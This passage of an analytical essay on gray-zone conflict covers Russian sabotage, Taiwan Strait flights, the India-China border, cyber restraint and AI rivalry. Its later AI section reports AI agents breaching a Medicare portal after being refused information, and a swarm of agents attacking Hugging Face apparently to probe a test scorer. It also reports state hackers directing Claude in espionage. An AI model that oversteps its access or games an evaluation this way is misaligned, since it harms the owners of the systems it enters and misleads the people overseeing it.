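But denial does little harm to the attacker. The GRU loses little when eight of its recruits are jailed in Estonia if it can hire eight more through Telegram. Kojala objects that protection alone leaves the initiative with Russia, which can look for an unguarded factory. He wants governments to go after the network as well, by charging named Russian officers and cutting off payments to local middlemen.

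In the model by Gannon and colleagues, good protection could provoke an open attack if gray-zone action is no longer worthwhile and the threat deterring open attack is weak. An open attack on NATO still looks like a bad choice for Russia, so better guards are unlikely to cause a war by themselves. A smaller escalation is more plausible. Someone flew a bomb over the fence at Leipzig, and an attacker who can't get a recruit past a guard may turn to drones, home-made bombs or less protected targets such as passenger trains. Bigger bombs are more likely to kill by accident. Protection therefore works best alongside a believable threat about what would follow a killing, but NATO has chosen to leave that threat vague.

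The NATO official who spoke to London Loves Business thinks firm action de-escalates because it shows the Russians that their threats won't work. That may be true if the Kremlin is only testing its opponents, but less so if it cares a great deal about the arms reaching Ukraine and is running out of quiet ways to stop them.

### A crime of gray-zone aggression

Maass proposes a legal remedy. The rule against armed attack discourages invasion, but he points out that it also discourages a victim of anything less from using force, because the victim would then look like the one who started the war. Governments facing aggression below that threshold get little help from the law. He would define and prohibit gray-zone aggression, make its methods international crimes, and build joint arrangements for attribution and policing.

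Under his draft, a state would commit gray-zone aggression if it used "unarmed means" to attack another's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence. He copied the rest of the wording from the International Criminal Court's definition of armed aggression so that the new offence would carry the same stigma. The listed examples would include election interference, disinformation, cyberattacks, sabotage, using migrants as a weapon and inciting insurrection. Leaders who planned such acts could face prosecution if the acts' character, gravity and scale made them manifest violations of the UN Charter.

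The second and third steps are meant to make an attack harder and more expensive before the aggressor acts. If more countries prosecute saboteurs and extradite them, a state has to recruit more people, pay them better and work harder to hide. If countries pool their intelligence, it becomes harder to stay anonymous. His model for pooling is the Five Eyes, the partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, though he notes that it has struggled to expand. He counts these measures as denial, even though each arrest punishes somebody, because many arrests together make a policy expensive and likely to fail.

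Maass considered and rejected the more obvious alternatives. Letting states use force in self-defence against severe sabotage or election interference would give them a right they mostly don't want to use, and it would give aggressors a pretext. Sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, so governments would be tempted to break an agreement to impose them, and only a minority of states imposed sanctions even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Rules for conducting gray-zone operations, modelled on the laws of war, would imply that some of those operations are legitimate.

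The first of those objections is relevant to NATO's 2016 position, which allows collective self-defence against a hybrid attack. Maass would keep a rigid distinction between armed aggression, which justifies war, and gray-zone aggression, which doesn't. His is the least provocative of the three alternatives because nobody threatens force. It would also permit gray-zone aggression more openly than NATO's position does, because defenders would promise an aggressor in advance that no sabotage will bring a military response.

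The draft has trouble with the cases that matter most. "Unarmed means" is a strange description of a drone with a bomb on it, or of men with axes boarding a navy boat, yet neither government treated these as an armed attack, so neither crime would cover them. The "gravity and scale" test also brings back the question of how much is enough. The first few warehouse fires would hardly qualify, and the hundredth might not either if a court judged each one separately.

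Enforcement is the larger problem. Arson is already a crime everywhere in Europe, but the officers who order it stay in Russia. Mongolia, a member of the International Criminal Court, let Putin visit in 2024 despite the court's warrant for his arrest. The Philippines won its arbitration case in 2016, yet China now has more coast guard ships at Scarborough Shoal than ever. Maass concedes that the United States, whose support would help most, has long used gray-zone methods and avoided being bound by international courts. He sees some hope because Xi and Putin both fear foreign-backed uprisings at home and might accept limits on outside interference. But they would probably want those limits to cover foreign broadcasters and human rights groups, which democracies would refuse.

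European governments could adopt the third step without waiting for any of that. A shared procedure for weighing evidence might have shortened the four weeks Germany took after Leipzig. A joint accusation by several countries would also be harder to dismiss as German election politics, as Putin tried to do with this one.

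## Do the same patterns appear in the Taiwan Strait, on the India-China border and in cyberspace?

Any law against gray-zone aggression would need governments to agree on a rule and then keep it. For decades, Chinese and Taiwanese aircraft mostly stayed on their own sides of a line in the Taiwan Strait that neither government had formally agreed to, until China began ignoring it in August 2022. China and India signed a ban on firearms near their disputed border, but in 2020 their soldiers killed one another there with rocks and clubs. Some scholars think rivals in cyberspace observe unwritten limits.

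### A line that disappeared in a month

The United States drew the median line down the middle of the Taiwan Strait in 1954. It served as an unofficial boundary, although Beijing never accepted it as legitimate, according to Lewis (2023), in *2022 in ADIZ Violations*. Going by his figures, there were fewer than two dozen known Chinese crossings before August 2022. That month Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China responded with military exercises larger than any it had held there before. In August, 302 Chinese aircraft crossed the line, and another 261 crossed by the end of the year, without either side firing at the other.

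The median line broke down even though its position was unambiguous on radar. Crossing it hurt nobody, and the airspace on the far side was international, so Taiwan had no legal ground for shooting. In Maass's terms, a single crossing took almost nothing from Taiwan, while shooting down a Chinese fighter risked a war. The line also gave Taiwan a buffer but gave China nothing it wanted, whereas both superpowers gained from the habit of not using nuclear weapons.

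Taiwan's defence ministry has published regular reports on Chinese flights since September 2020. It first counted aircraft that entered the island's air defence identification zone, an area beyond its territorial airspace where Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft. Later totals cover every Chinese military flight the ministry detects around the island.

| Year | Aircraft entering the zone | All sorties around Taiwan |
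|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 380 | – |
| 2021 | 972 | – |
| 2022 | 1,738 | – |
| 2023 | 1,703 | 4,734 |
| 2024 | 3,615 | 5,107 |
| 2025 | – | 5,317 to about 5,700 |
| 2026, to October | – | 2,264 |

Entries into the zone fell slightly in 2023. A ruling-party report described in Taipei Times (2026) makes it look as if flights nearly tripled that year because it mixes the two columns, going from 1,738 in 2022 to 4,734 in 2023. Entries more than doubled in 2024, according to *China's military coercion of Taiwan*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The lower total for 2025 comes from ANI, an Indian news agency.

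Crossings of the median line grew faster than the figures in either column. TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?* reports that they averaged more than 300 a month after President Lai Ching-te took office in May 2024. ANI reports 3,867 crossings in 2025, nearly seven times the 564 in 2022. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) divides the Chinese flights since 2020 into five phases, each building on the one before.

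Sorties then fell to 2,264 in the first ten months of 2026, about half as many as in the same months of 2025, according to *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026). Each month's total was lower than a year earlier. October crossings of the median line fell from 366 in 2024 to 222 in 2025 and 137 in 2026.

This is not a return to the old restraint. In October 2026, 59 per cent of Chinese sorties crossed the median line, down from 70 per cent a year earlier. A quiet month now brings several times as many crossings as Taiwan knew of in all the years before Pelosi's visit combined.

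Some of the pressure has also moved to the sea. Between January and May 2026, the monthly count of Chinese government ships around Taiwan, excluding warships, never exceeded 46. In October it was 165. That month two Chinese cutters circled Dongsha, a Taiwan-held island in the northern South China Sea, for most of two days. On 31 October the Chinese coast guard announced a "regular law-enforcement patrol" east of Taiwan, which Taiwan's coast guard called "fake law enforcement, real harassment". These moves resemble China's approach at Scarborough Shoal, where the daily presence of its cutters established a claim to police the water.

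Nobody outside Beijing knows why the flights fell. Taiwan counted only 15 sorties in the five days from 24 September, during and just after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Connell thinks this fits a military that applies pressure before high-level diplomacy and stands down during it, but his only evidence is the timing. One visit also can't explain ten months of lower numbers.

The next line is Taiwan's territorial airspace, which extends 12 nautical miles from its coast. When Lewis wrote in March 2023, nobody had publicly tracked a Chinese military aircraft inside it. This boundary should be harder to erase than the median line because international law recognises it and Taiwan would have a much stronger case for firing at an aircraft that crossed it. But Chinese aircraft can now fly much closer to it before anyone has to decide whether they mean to cross.

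### A ban on guns

India and China have never agreed on where their border runs. Their armies face each other across the Line of Actual Control, and in several places they disagree about where that line is. A patrol can therefore enter what the other army considers its own territory while believing it is still on its own side. Kofman counts China's moves in Ladakh, at the western end of the border, among the faits accomplis that tend to occur along ill-defined boundaries.

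In 1996 India and China agreed that neither would open fire or set off explosives within two kilometres of the Line of Actual Control. The text, quoted in Firstpost's *Galwan Valley face-off*, also bans hunting with guns there. This is about as close as a border dispute comes to Schelling's "no gas", because the rule is a flat prohibition, both sides signed it, and anyone nearby can hear a violation.

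In the spring of 2020, China diverted troops from an exercise in Tibet to the border in eastern Ladakh, and India sent reinforcements. Senior commanders met on 6 June, and both sides said they would settle the matter peacefully. On the night of 15 June, more than 900 soldiers from each army fought for several hours in the Galwan Valley, according to the Indian journalist Banerjee. Chinese soldiers used stones, steel poles and bamboo poles studded with nails. Most of the dead fell from the cliffs into a narrow valley and the freezing river, at an altitude of about 15,000 feet.

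Twenty Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died in a clash on the India-China border, according to *Negotiating the India-China Standoff* (Chadha, 2024). They were the first deaths on that border since 1975. Another 76 Indians were injured, according to the journalist Liu. The South China Morning Post reported that no shots were fired, but it was the deadliest clash between India and China since 1967.

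India's foreign ministry cited the 1996 pact and another from 2005 to explain why its soldiers had not used firearms. The rule probably saved many lives, because some 1,800 men were crowded together in the dark. Banerjee thinks the death toll would have been many times higher if the troops had fired. Gunfire might also have drawn in the units behind them.

But the agreement bans only certain weapons, so soldiers can still hurt each other with other weapons, and two dozen men died without anyone breaking the ban on guns. President Marcos's line has the opposite weakness, because it is defined by a result and leaves the means open.

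The ban may even have encouraged the brawl, because soldiers who trust that nobody will shoot are more willing to come within arm's length of the enemy. FPRI's *Persistent Problems with the Gray Zone and an Old Way Forward*, published before Galwan, compares the India-China border with the Korean Demilitarized Zone. In Korea, soldiers exchange fire when troops just approach the line, so an incursion by several hundred North Koreans would probably start a war. The line between India and China was poorly marked, few troops stood close to it, and the two governments had spent decades building ways to defuse stand-offs. Incursions there were common and nearly always ended peacefully. Galwan was the exception, and by then far more troops than usual were facing each other.

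The ban on firearms held during the deadly clash at Galwan but began to weaken within three months, because the killings had changed what each side expected of the other. Indian newspapers reported in June 2020 that the Indian army had given its commanders freedom to use firearms in extraordinary circumstances. On 7 September, each army accused the other of firing warning shots near Pangong Tso, a lake south of Galwan. The shots hit nobody, but they were the first that either side had acknowledged on the border in 45 years.

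It did not collapse. The foreign ministers met in Moscow three days after the shots, and over the next two years the armies pulled back from four of the places where they had faced off. Then the talks stalled. China refused to withdraw at Depsang and Demchok, which it treated as older disputes, and wanted trade and diplomacy to resume regardless. India refused to let relations recover until China withdrew. In December 2022, during the stalemate, troops clashed at Yangtse, in the eastern part of the border, again without guns.

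The two sides agreed on patrols at Depsang and Demchok in October 2024, and in December India's foreign minister said that disengagement had been "achieved in full". It had taken more than four years and 21 rounds of talks between senior commanders. According to Chadha, the two armies together still had over 100,000 troops deployed near the border. Relations have improved since. Prime Minister Narendra Modi made his first visit to China in seven years in August 2025, and direct flights resumed that autumn.

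As at Second Thomas Shoal, a violent clash at Galwan led the rivals to back away from a particular kind of confrontation. Galwan was far deadlier, and repairing relations took much longer. India also had leverage that Manila lacks, because China wanted to keep India's large market open, and India refused to restore normal relations until the troops had moved.

### Constant contact in cyberspace

States use computer networks to break into each other's ministries, copy the personal files of officials and plant software in power companies. Much of this would be an outrage if soldiers did it in person, but hardly any of it has led to fighting.

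Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue in *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?* (2019) that deterrence makes little sense in cyberspace because everyone's networks are connected, so rivals are always in contact and there is no border to defend. States gain through many small operations whose effects add up, such as stealing a rival's designs for years. Because these gains are available without war, each side has reason to keep its operations below the equivalent of an armed attack. Fischerkeller and Harknett call this pattern "agreed competition", adapting an idea of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Rivals reach the agreement tacitly, through what they do and refrain from doing, and within its limits they act and counteract without escalating towards war. US Cyber Command adopted a similar view in 2018 under the name "persistent engagement", which means operating continually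 in rivals' networks instead of waiting for an attack.

In the best-known early count of cyber incidents, *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011. They found 110 incidents, which they grouped into 45 disputes, and only 20 of the pairs had any. Most of the incidents were minor. Valeriano and Maness conclude that states use cyber tools with more restraint than the talk of cyber war suggests.

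Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan go further in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), arguing that cyber operations are badly suited to escalation. A government can't retaliate immediately by hacking unless it broke into the right network months earlier. The effects are uncertain, often temporary, and usually milder than a missile's. Operations that depend on secrecy are also a poor way to make threats. The Lonergans think cyber operations can even help calm a crisis, because they let a leader respond without killing anyone. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

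If rivals hold back in cyberspace because of a tacit agreement, their restraint could erode, as respect for the median line in the Taiwan Strait has. If they hold back because the attacks are hard to carry out, their restraint will last only as long as the attacks stay hard, and AI could make them easier by speeding up the search for weak points. A decade of mild incidents is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't prove that rivals have agreed to hold back.

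The main reason for concern about cyberspace is a set of intrusions that have not yet done any damage. In February 2024 American cybersecurity agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, had broken into organisations that run communications, energy, transport and water systems in the United States and its territories, including Guam, and in some cases had kept access for at least five years. The agencies saw little sign of ordinary spying and concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denies responsibility. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024.

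Datasets of incidents understate the danger of such an intrusion. It scores low on any scale of severity because it has broken nothing, even though it could allow damage later. In 2015 a group of governments that included the United States, China and Russia agreed at the United Nations that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in peacetime, but that rule doesn't cover an intruder who stays inside a water company's network for five years without damaging anything.

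Cyber intrusions sometimes lead to damage. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainians for several hours. On the morning of the 2022 invasion, another Russian cyberattack disabled satellite modems that Ukraine's forces were using. Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, reported in January 2026 that attackers had struck some 30 wind and solar farms and a large heating plant on 29 December 2025. Electricity and heat kept flowing, but the attack came in midwinter and was meant to be destructive. Security researchers linked it to Russian state hackers but disagreed about which group. Poland did not respond with force.

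Researchers have not settled whether, or under what conditions, victims would respond to such attacks with force. Sukin and Hedgecock's *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* notes the continuing debate over whether cyber operations and proxies are escalatory, and it tests reactions to both in survey experiments. The respondents were 735 American military cadets, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Research on gray-zone conflicts*. Cadets may one day command troops, but a survey can't reproduce the pressure on a cabinet whose capital has lost its water supply.

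Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that hacking may relieve pressure in calm times, because it gives governments an alternative to fighting. In an acute crisis, the same access to rivals' networks could push them towards war, since a government that expects to be hit has a reason to strike before its rival switches off its communications. On this view, the mild record of cyber conflict since 2001 comes mostly from calm times and is weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis over Taiwan, for which the Volt Typhoon intrusions look designed.

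### What the record of crises shows

According to The Diplomat's *Shadow Risk* (2022), security officials lack a systematic understanding of when gray-zone moves become a step towards war. Murauskaite, Quinn and Wilkenfeld, a group at the University of Maryland, tried to develop one from history in *Regime, Power, and the Use of Violence in Gray Zone International Crises*. They used the International Crisis Behavior database, which covers crises since 1918. It includes cases in which a government believes that another state threatens its basic values, that it has limited time to respond, and that fighting has become more likely than usual.

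The study covers 210 opening moves by challengers and 210 responses by defenders from 1990 to 2015. Coders sorted each into one of three levels, from lowest to highest: ordinary non-violent acts, gray-zone acts, and open, direct violence. Anything a proxy did counted as gray-zone, while open violence by a state itself counted as the highest level. For the remaining acts, coders judged the intention with the help of a list of more than 30 typical gray-zone moves. A defender escalated if its response was on a higher level than the challenger's act, so a response to open violence could not count as escalation.

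Only 12 of the defenders' 210 responses, about 6 per cent, used gray-zone tactics. Most defenders who faced open violence responded with open violence. Challengers were about 22 percentage points more likely to open with direct violence when their rival was roughly equal in power. The most encouraging finding for rivals such as China and the Philippines is that challengers tended to prefer gray-zone tactics when the two states had a long history of conflict, possibly because they had learned to read each other's signals.

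The team called these results initial and tentative, with good reason. The sample was incomplete, and they used a looser standard of statistical significance than usual. Some findings changed when they extended the data. *Key Factors in Crisis Escalation* (Murauskaite, 2024), which draws on 360 crises from 1963 to 2015, doesn't repeat the result about equals and violence. It reports that challengers who face near-equals lean towards gray tools over ordinary non-violent ones, with no such effect for open violence. States with mixed regimes, partly democratic and partly authoritarian, escalated least when challenged in the first study but most in the larger one, so this finding is no basis for policy.

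The results about proxies seem more reliable. *Escalation Management in Gray Zone Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Murauskaite and colleagues, 2021) compared 81 crises triggered by a proxy with 288 in which the challenger acted directly.

| Opening act | Crises | Defender's response was violent | Defender attacked the challenger itself during the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent, by the challenger | 150 | 29% | 41% |
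| Violent, by the challenger | 138 | 58% | 81% |
| Non-violent, by a proxy | 10 | 50% | 10% |
| Violent, by a proxy | 71 | 79% | 68% |

Defenders responded violently to proxy violence more often than to a state's own violence, even though states use proxies largely to avoid retaliation. The difference remained after the team controlled for regime type, relative power and the gravity of the threat. In a follow-up article in 2022, Wilkenfeld and colleagues therefore question whether proxies limit the damage to the states that use them. Two-thirds of the states behind a violent proxy were themselves attacked at some point, compared with four-fifths of those that had attacked openly, but the team considers this difference inconclusive.

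This seems to contradict the European experience, where no government has used force over Russia's hired arsonists. But the proxies in the Maryland data were mostly armed groups fighting for their own survival, very different from a debtor recruited on Telegram. The database also includes only cases in which a government already thought fighting had become more likely, so it leaves out a warehouse fire that ends in an ordinary criminal trial.

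### The contests that drop out

All of these records leave out the failures, because a gray-zone contest that turns into a war no longer counts as a gray-zone contest. Anyone who studies current gray-zone rivalries therefore sees only those that have not become wars.

If 100 such contests begin in the same year and each has a 5 per cent chance of becoming an open war in any given year, about 64 will have become wars after 20 years. A researcher who examines only the other 36 will find two decades without a war in every case and might well conclude that gray-zone rivalry is stable, even though each contest began with nearly a two-in-three chance of becoming a war within 20 years.

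In reality some rivalries are more dangerous than others, so those that survive tend to be the safer ones. If half of the 100 contests carry a yearly risk of 10 per cent and the other half a risk of 1 per cent, about 47 remain after 20 years, and 41 of them belong to the safer half. The average yearly risk among the survivors is about 2 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent at the start. Their calm is a fair guide to their own future but a poor guide to a new contest, because nobody yet knows which half it belongs to.

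At the end of 2021, most lists of gray-zone conflicts included Ukraine. Two months later, it had become the largest war in Europe since 1945. The Maryland data stop in 2015, so they cover the start of the conflict but not its escalation into full-scale war. Murauskaite, like Olink, thinks the weak Western response in 2014 emboldened Russia, but she bases that judgement on hindsight about one case, not on her statistics.

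Definitions can also hide failures. The FPRI essay that compared the Korean and Himalayan borders proposes reserving "gray zone" for acts with a moderate risk of setting off violence. It excludes Russia's annexation of Crimea because, it argues, the risk there was always high. That may be true, but it is much easier to say after the fighting has started. If analysts decide that each contest that goes wrong never belonged in the category, the gray zone will look safe no matter what happens in it.

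The crisis database has the opposite bias. It includes only disputes that already seemed likely to turn violent, so it overstates how dangerous the typical gray-zone act is. Counts of cyber incidents and patrols include thousands of acts that nobody thought would lead to war, so they understate the danger of the rare act that might.

A better method is to list the contests under way at some past date and see how each one turned out. In the summer of 2014, Russia was putting pressure on Ukraine and, more quietly, on the Baltic states, while China was pressuring the Philippines, Taiwan and India. By late 2026, the contest over Ukraine had become a full-scale war. In the contest between China and India, two dozen soldiers had been killed in a single night before tensions eased. In the other three, neither side had reported a soldier killed by the other. One war among five contests in twelve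 years is too little data to calculate a rate, and a list compiled today will favour rivalries that later became famous. Still, this record is less reassuring than one that includes only the four contests that did not become full-scale wars.

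## Why is a bright line hard to draw between rivals that use AI?

The five contests of 2014 all had an upper limit that soldiers could recognise, even in Ukraine, where Russia eventually crossed it. Governments now also compete through artificial intelligence, and it is much less clear what the limit would be. People who want one often start from the example of nuclear weapons.

Nuclear use works as a bright line for four reasons. An explosion either happens or it doesn't. Seismometers and satellites detect it within minutes. Only nine states have the weapons, so investigators could probably work out who used one. And nuclear use is so rare that a single case would stand out from other military activity. A bright line is harder to draw for AI because its use is a matter of degree, harder to detect and attribute, and much more common.

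### AI compared with nuclear use

According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a country's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once, while the strategic value of AI grows gradually as models improve. A model that finds software flaws a little faster than last year's gives its owner a slightly bigger advantage. If governments banned models above a certain level of skill, they would have to justify that exact cutoff, much like Schelling's problem of explaining why a rule should allow ten bombs but not eleven.

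Uses of AI also differ by degrees. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that small AI-steered drones could let armies, and possibly private groups, cause havoc without obviously crossing a red line for nuclear war. One drone over an airbase is a nuisance and a thousand might disable the bombers there, but no particular number in between turns harassment into war.

Outsiders also struggle to tell how far a rival's AI has advanced. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats this as one of the first and most obvious limits of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. In satellite images, a data center looks the same whether its AI chips are training a translation model or one that plans cyberattacks, and often a single model can do both.

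*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, and that the world has no shared sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Some of the researchers it covers conclude that governments should monitor chips instead of trying to measure what models can do. By counting chips, a government could roughly estimate its rival's computing power. But the rival could respect any limit on chips and still use an old model to break into a ministry.

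Hostile uses of AI are harder to attribute because so many organisations have the technology. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that governments cannot lock down AI development because it is spread over tens of firms and countries. It recommends that they concentrate on norms of responsible behaviour, drawing on experience with cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons. That is realistic, but the 2015 UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure did not stop Volt Typhoon from getting into American water systems.

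Millions of people use AI models every day, including soldiers, spies and criminals, so a rule of "no AI" is as unworkable as a rule of "no coercion".

Fear of retaliation also supports nuclear restraint, and a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, may lack an equivalent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two situations formally. In a nuclear stand-off, a state is indifferent between striking first and waiting when the prize is worth

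V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of the attack, D is the damage if the rival retaliates, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal first. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is one half, the prize must be worth more than 102 to justify a strike. If D rises to 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,002. If D stays at 100 but π falls to one tenth, the figure is 910. The worse the war would be, and the safer the rival's missiles, the less tempting it is to strike.

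In the paper's model of the AGI race, the size of the danger, D, doesn't affect either side's willingness to wait, even if it is enormous. A state that waits expects its rival to go ahead and run the same risk of a catastrophe that would hit everyone. This result holds only if waiting leaves the danger unchanged. If one side's pause persuaded the other to pause, or gave both time to make their systems safer, D would matter again. The model explains why governments that distrust each other might race, but it takes the distrust as given. *Against racing to AGI* draws the opposite practical conclusion, that the variety of risks is a strong reason not to race.

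*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that fear of sabotage could restrain AI projects much as fear of retaliation has restrained nuclear powers. Schelling attributed much of nuclear weapons' uniqueness to "their being perceived as unique", which he called an established convention. Rivals could in principle create a convention against a particular use of AI if the rule were as simple as "none".

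### Spying, propaganda and copied models

States already use AI against each other below any threshold. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity on its service. Two months later, its paper *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, had used Claude for spying. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The AI did up to 90 per cent of the intrusion work, according to Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

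Anthropic could see what the operators asked its model to do, so it has good evidence that the campaign happened, but its evidence about who ordered it is harder to judge. Security researchers complained that the company had published no technical traces that others could check. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he wasn't familiar with the report and that China opposes hacking. Anthropic also had mixed interests, because the case showed both that its product was useful to spies and that the company was good at catching them.

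Without AI, this would have been an ordinary spying operation of the kind states have carried out for decades without fighting over it. AI made it faster and reduced the number of skilled people it needed. That could make such operations much more frequent while leaving each one as tolerable as before, and a rule based on the type of act wouldn't account for the increase.

AI has had a similar effect on propaganda. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models to write or translate posts and comments. It said none had gained a meaningfully larger audience by doing so. A study led by Morgan Wack in *PNAS Nexus* (2025) followed a website with links to Russia that began using AI to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found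 them about as persuasive as the old ones. Moscow and Beijing routinely deny running such campaigns. Even a successful article only adds to what people were already reading, so it is hard to say how many articles would amount to an attack.

Companies have also accused rivals of copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had done this with its models. DeepSeek replied indirectly that September, in material published with a paper in *Nature*. It said it had trained its base model on web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model might have picked up some of their knowledge. In February 2026 Anthropic made a more specific accusation, that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts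 to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

DeepSeek's explanation could well be true, because AI-written text is all over the web, but it would not account for the thousands of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic alleges. But copying a chatbot this way consists of asking it questions, as its customers do, and only the quantity and purpose distinguish it from ordinary use. Even deliberate copying by a company wouldn't show that its government was involved.

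### "The agent did it"

In 2026 several companies' AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) entered outside systems without permission. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines in an internal test got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, after the portal had refused it some information. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

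OpenAI found the incident in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. It said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and made the case public two weeks later. His government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The taskforce will consider whether anyone committed a crime and whether the law suits a world with AI agents. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles nevertheless called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later used emails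 and texts to show that there were delays in Canberra too.

Other cases followed the same pattern. In July OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and it took OpenAI another four days to find that its own agents had probably done it. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. Anthropic admitted on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites over the summer. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face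 breach.

Australia's systems had not detected the intrusion in the twelve weeks before OpenAI's email. If they had, officials would have seen an unknown party reading non-public files on a government health site. They might reasonably have suspected criminals, since a 2022 breach at the health insurer Medibank had exposed the data of about 9.7 million people. They might also have suspected a foreign intelligence service, and nothing in the files would have suggested that the intruder was a research assistant looking for numbers.

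OpenAI's nationality probably also influenced Australia's response. Canberra was angry at OpenAI but did not accuse the United States, its closest ally. If a Chinese company's agent had done the same thing, Australian officials would almost certainly have asked whether Beijing was behind it, and they would have had trouble telling whether a Chinese denial was sincere.

A state can more easily excuse an intrusion as an accident when AI agents sometimes cause real ones. In a hypothetical example, a government knows from experience that of 100 intrusions of a certain kind each year, states order 90 and criminals carry out 10. It publicly accuses a state only when it is at least 85 per cent sure, so it can usually make the accusation. Then stray AI agents begin causing another 25 intrusions a year that leave the same traces. States are now behind 90 out of 125, or 72 per cent, so the government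 stays silent unless it has better evidence, even though states order as many intrusions as before.

A government could give an AI agent a vaguely worded task near a rival's network, keep whatever it brought back, and, if caught, apologise and say the agent had exceeded its orders. President Monroe made the same excuse for General Jackson's actions in Florida, but it would be more believable now because AI agents are known to exceed their orders sometimes.

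The opposite mistake, treating an accident as a deliberate attack, could be more dangerous. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, points out that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might not be able to tell this from an attack that was ordered. If the target were a nuclear command network, leaders might have minutes to decide. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes her proposal that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai would add a military hotline for AI incidents. A hotline would let Beijing quickly tell Washington that an attack was an accident,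 but Washington would still have to decide whether to believe it.

Governments could weaken the excuse that an AI agent's damage was unintended by holding the agent's operator, or the operator's country, responsible whatever the cause. But few governments would accept responsibility for every private company on their territory, and victims would still have to find out whose agent it was.

### AI also makes some acts harder to hide

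AI helps defenders see what a rival is doing. Ships in the South China Sea can switch off the signals that AMTI counts, but they can't easily hide from satellite radar, and software can now search far more images than people could. A 2024 study in *Nature*, led by Fernando Paolo of the monitoring group Global Fishing Watch, used this method on images from 2017 to 2021 and found that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. If a militia fleet claims to be fishing, the same method could show where each boat spends its days.

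AI can also help with attribution. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to go through the large amount of data the spying campaign had left behind. AI agents may even be easier to investigate than people, because a developer can record every step they take. Nobody has a comparable record of what the captain of the Chinese cutter intended near Sabina Shoal in September, but METR could study the agents that attacked Hugging Face partly because they had left over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board.

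These gains would matter most at sea, where the main dispute is often about who was where. They help less when both sides agree on what happened and argue about why. An agent's logs belong to whoever runs it, and OpenAI took weeks to share what it knew. An intelligence service that used an agent for sabotage would share nothing. AI can also produce convincing false video, which would make the footage Manila releases after each incident less persuasive.

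Better surveillance may also weaken the one bright line that has held. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI could make it much easier to find warheads, missiles and nuclear submarines. That would raise π in the formula for a first strike and make waiting less attractive.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

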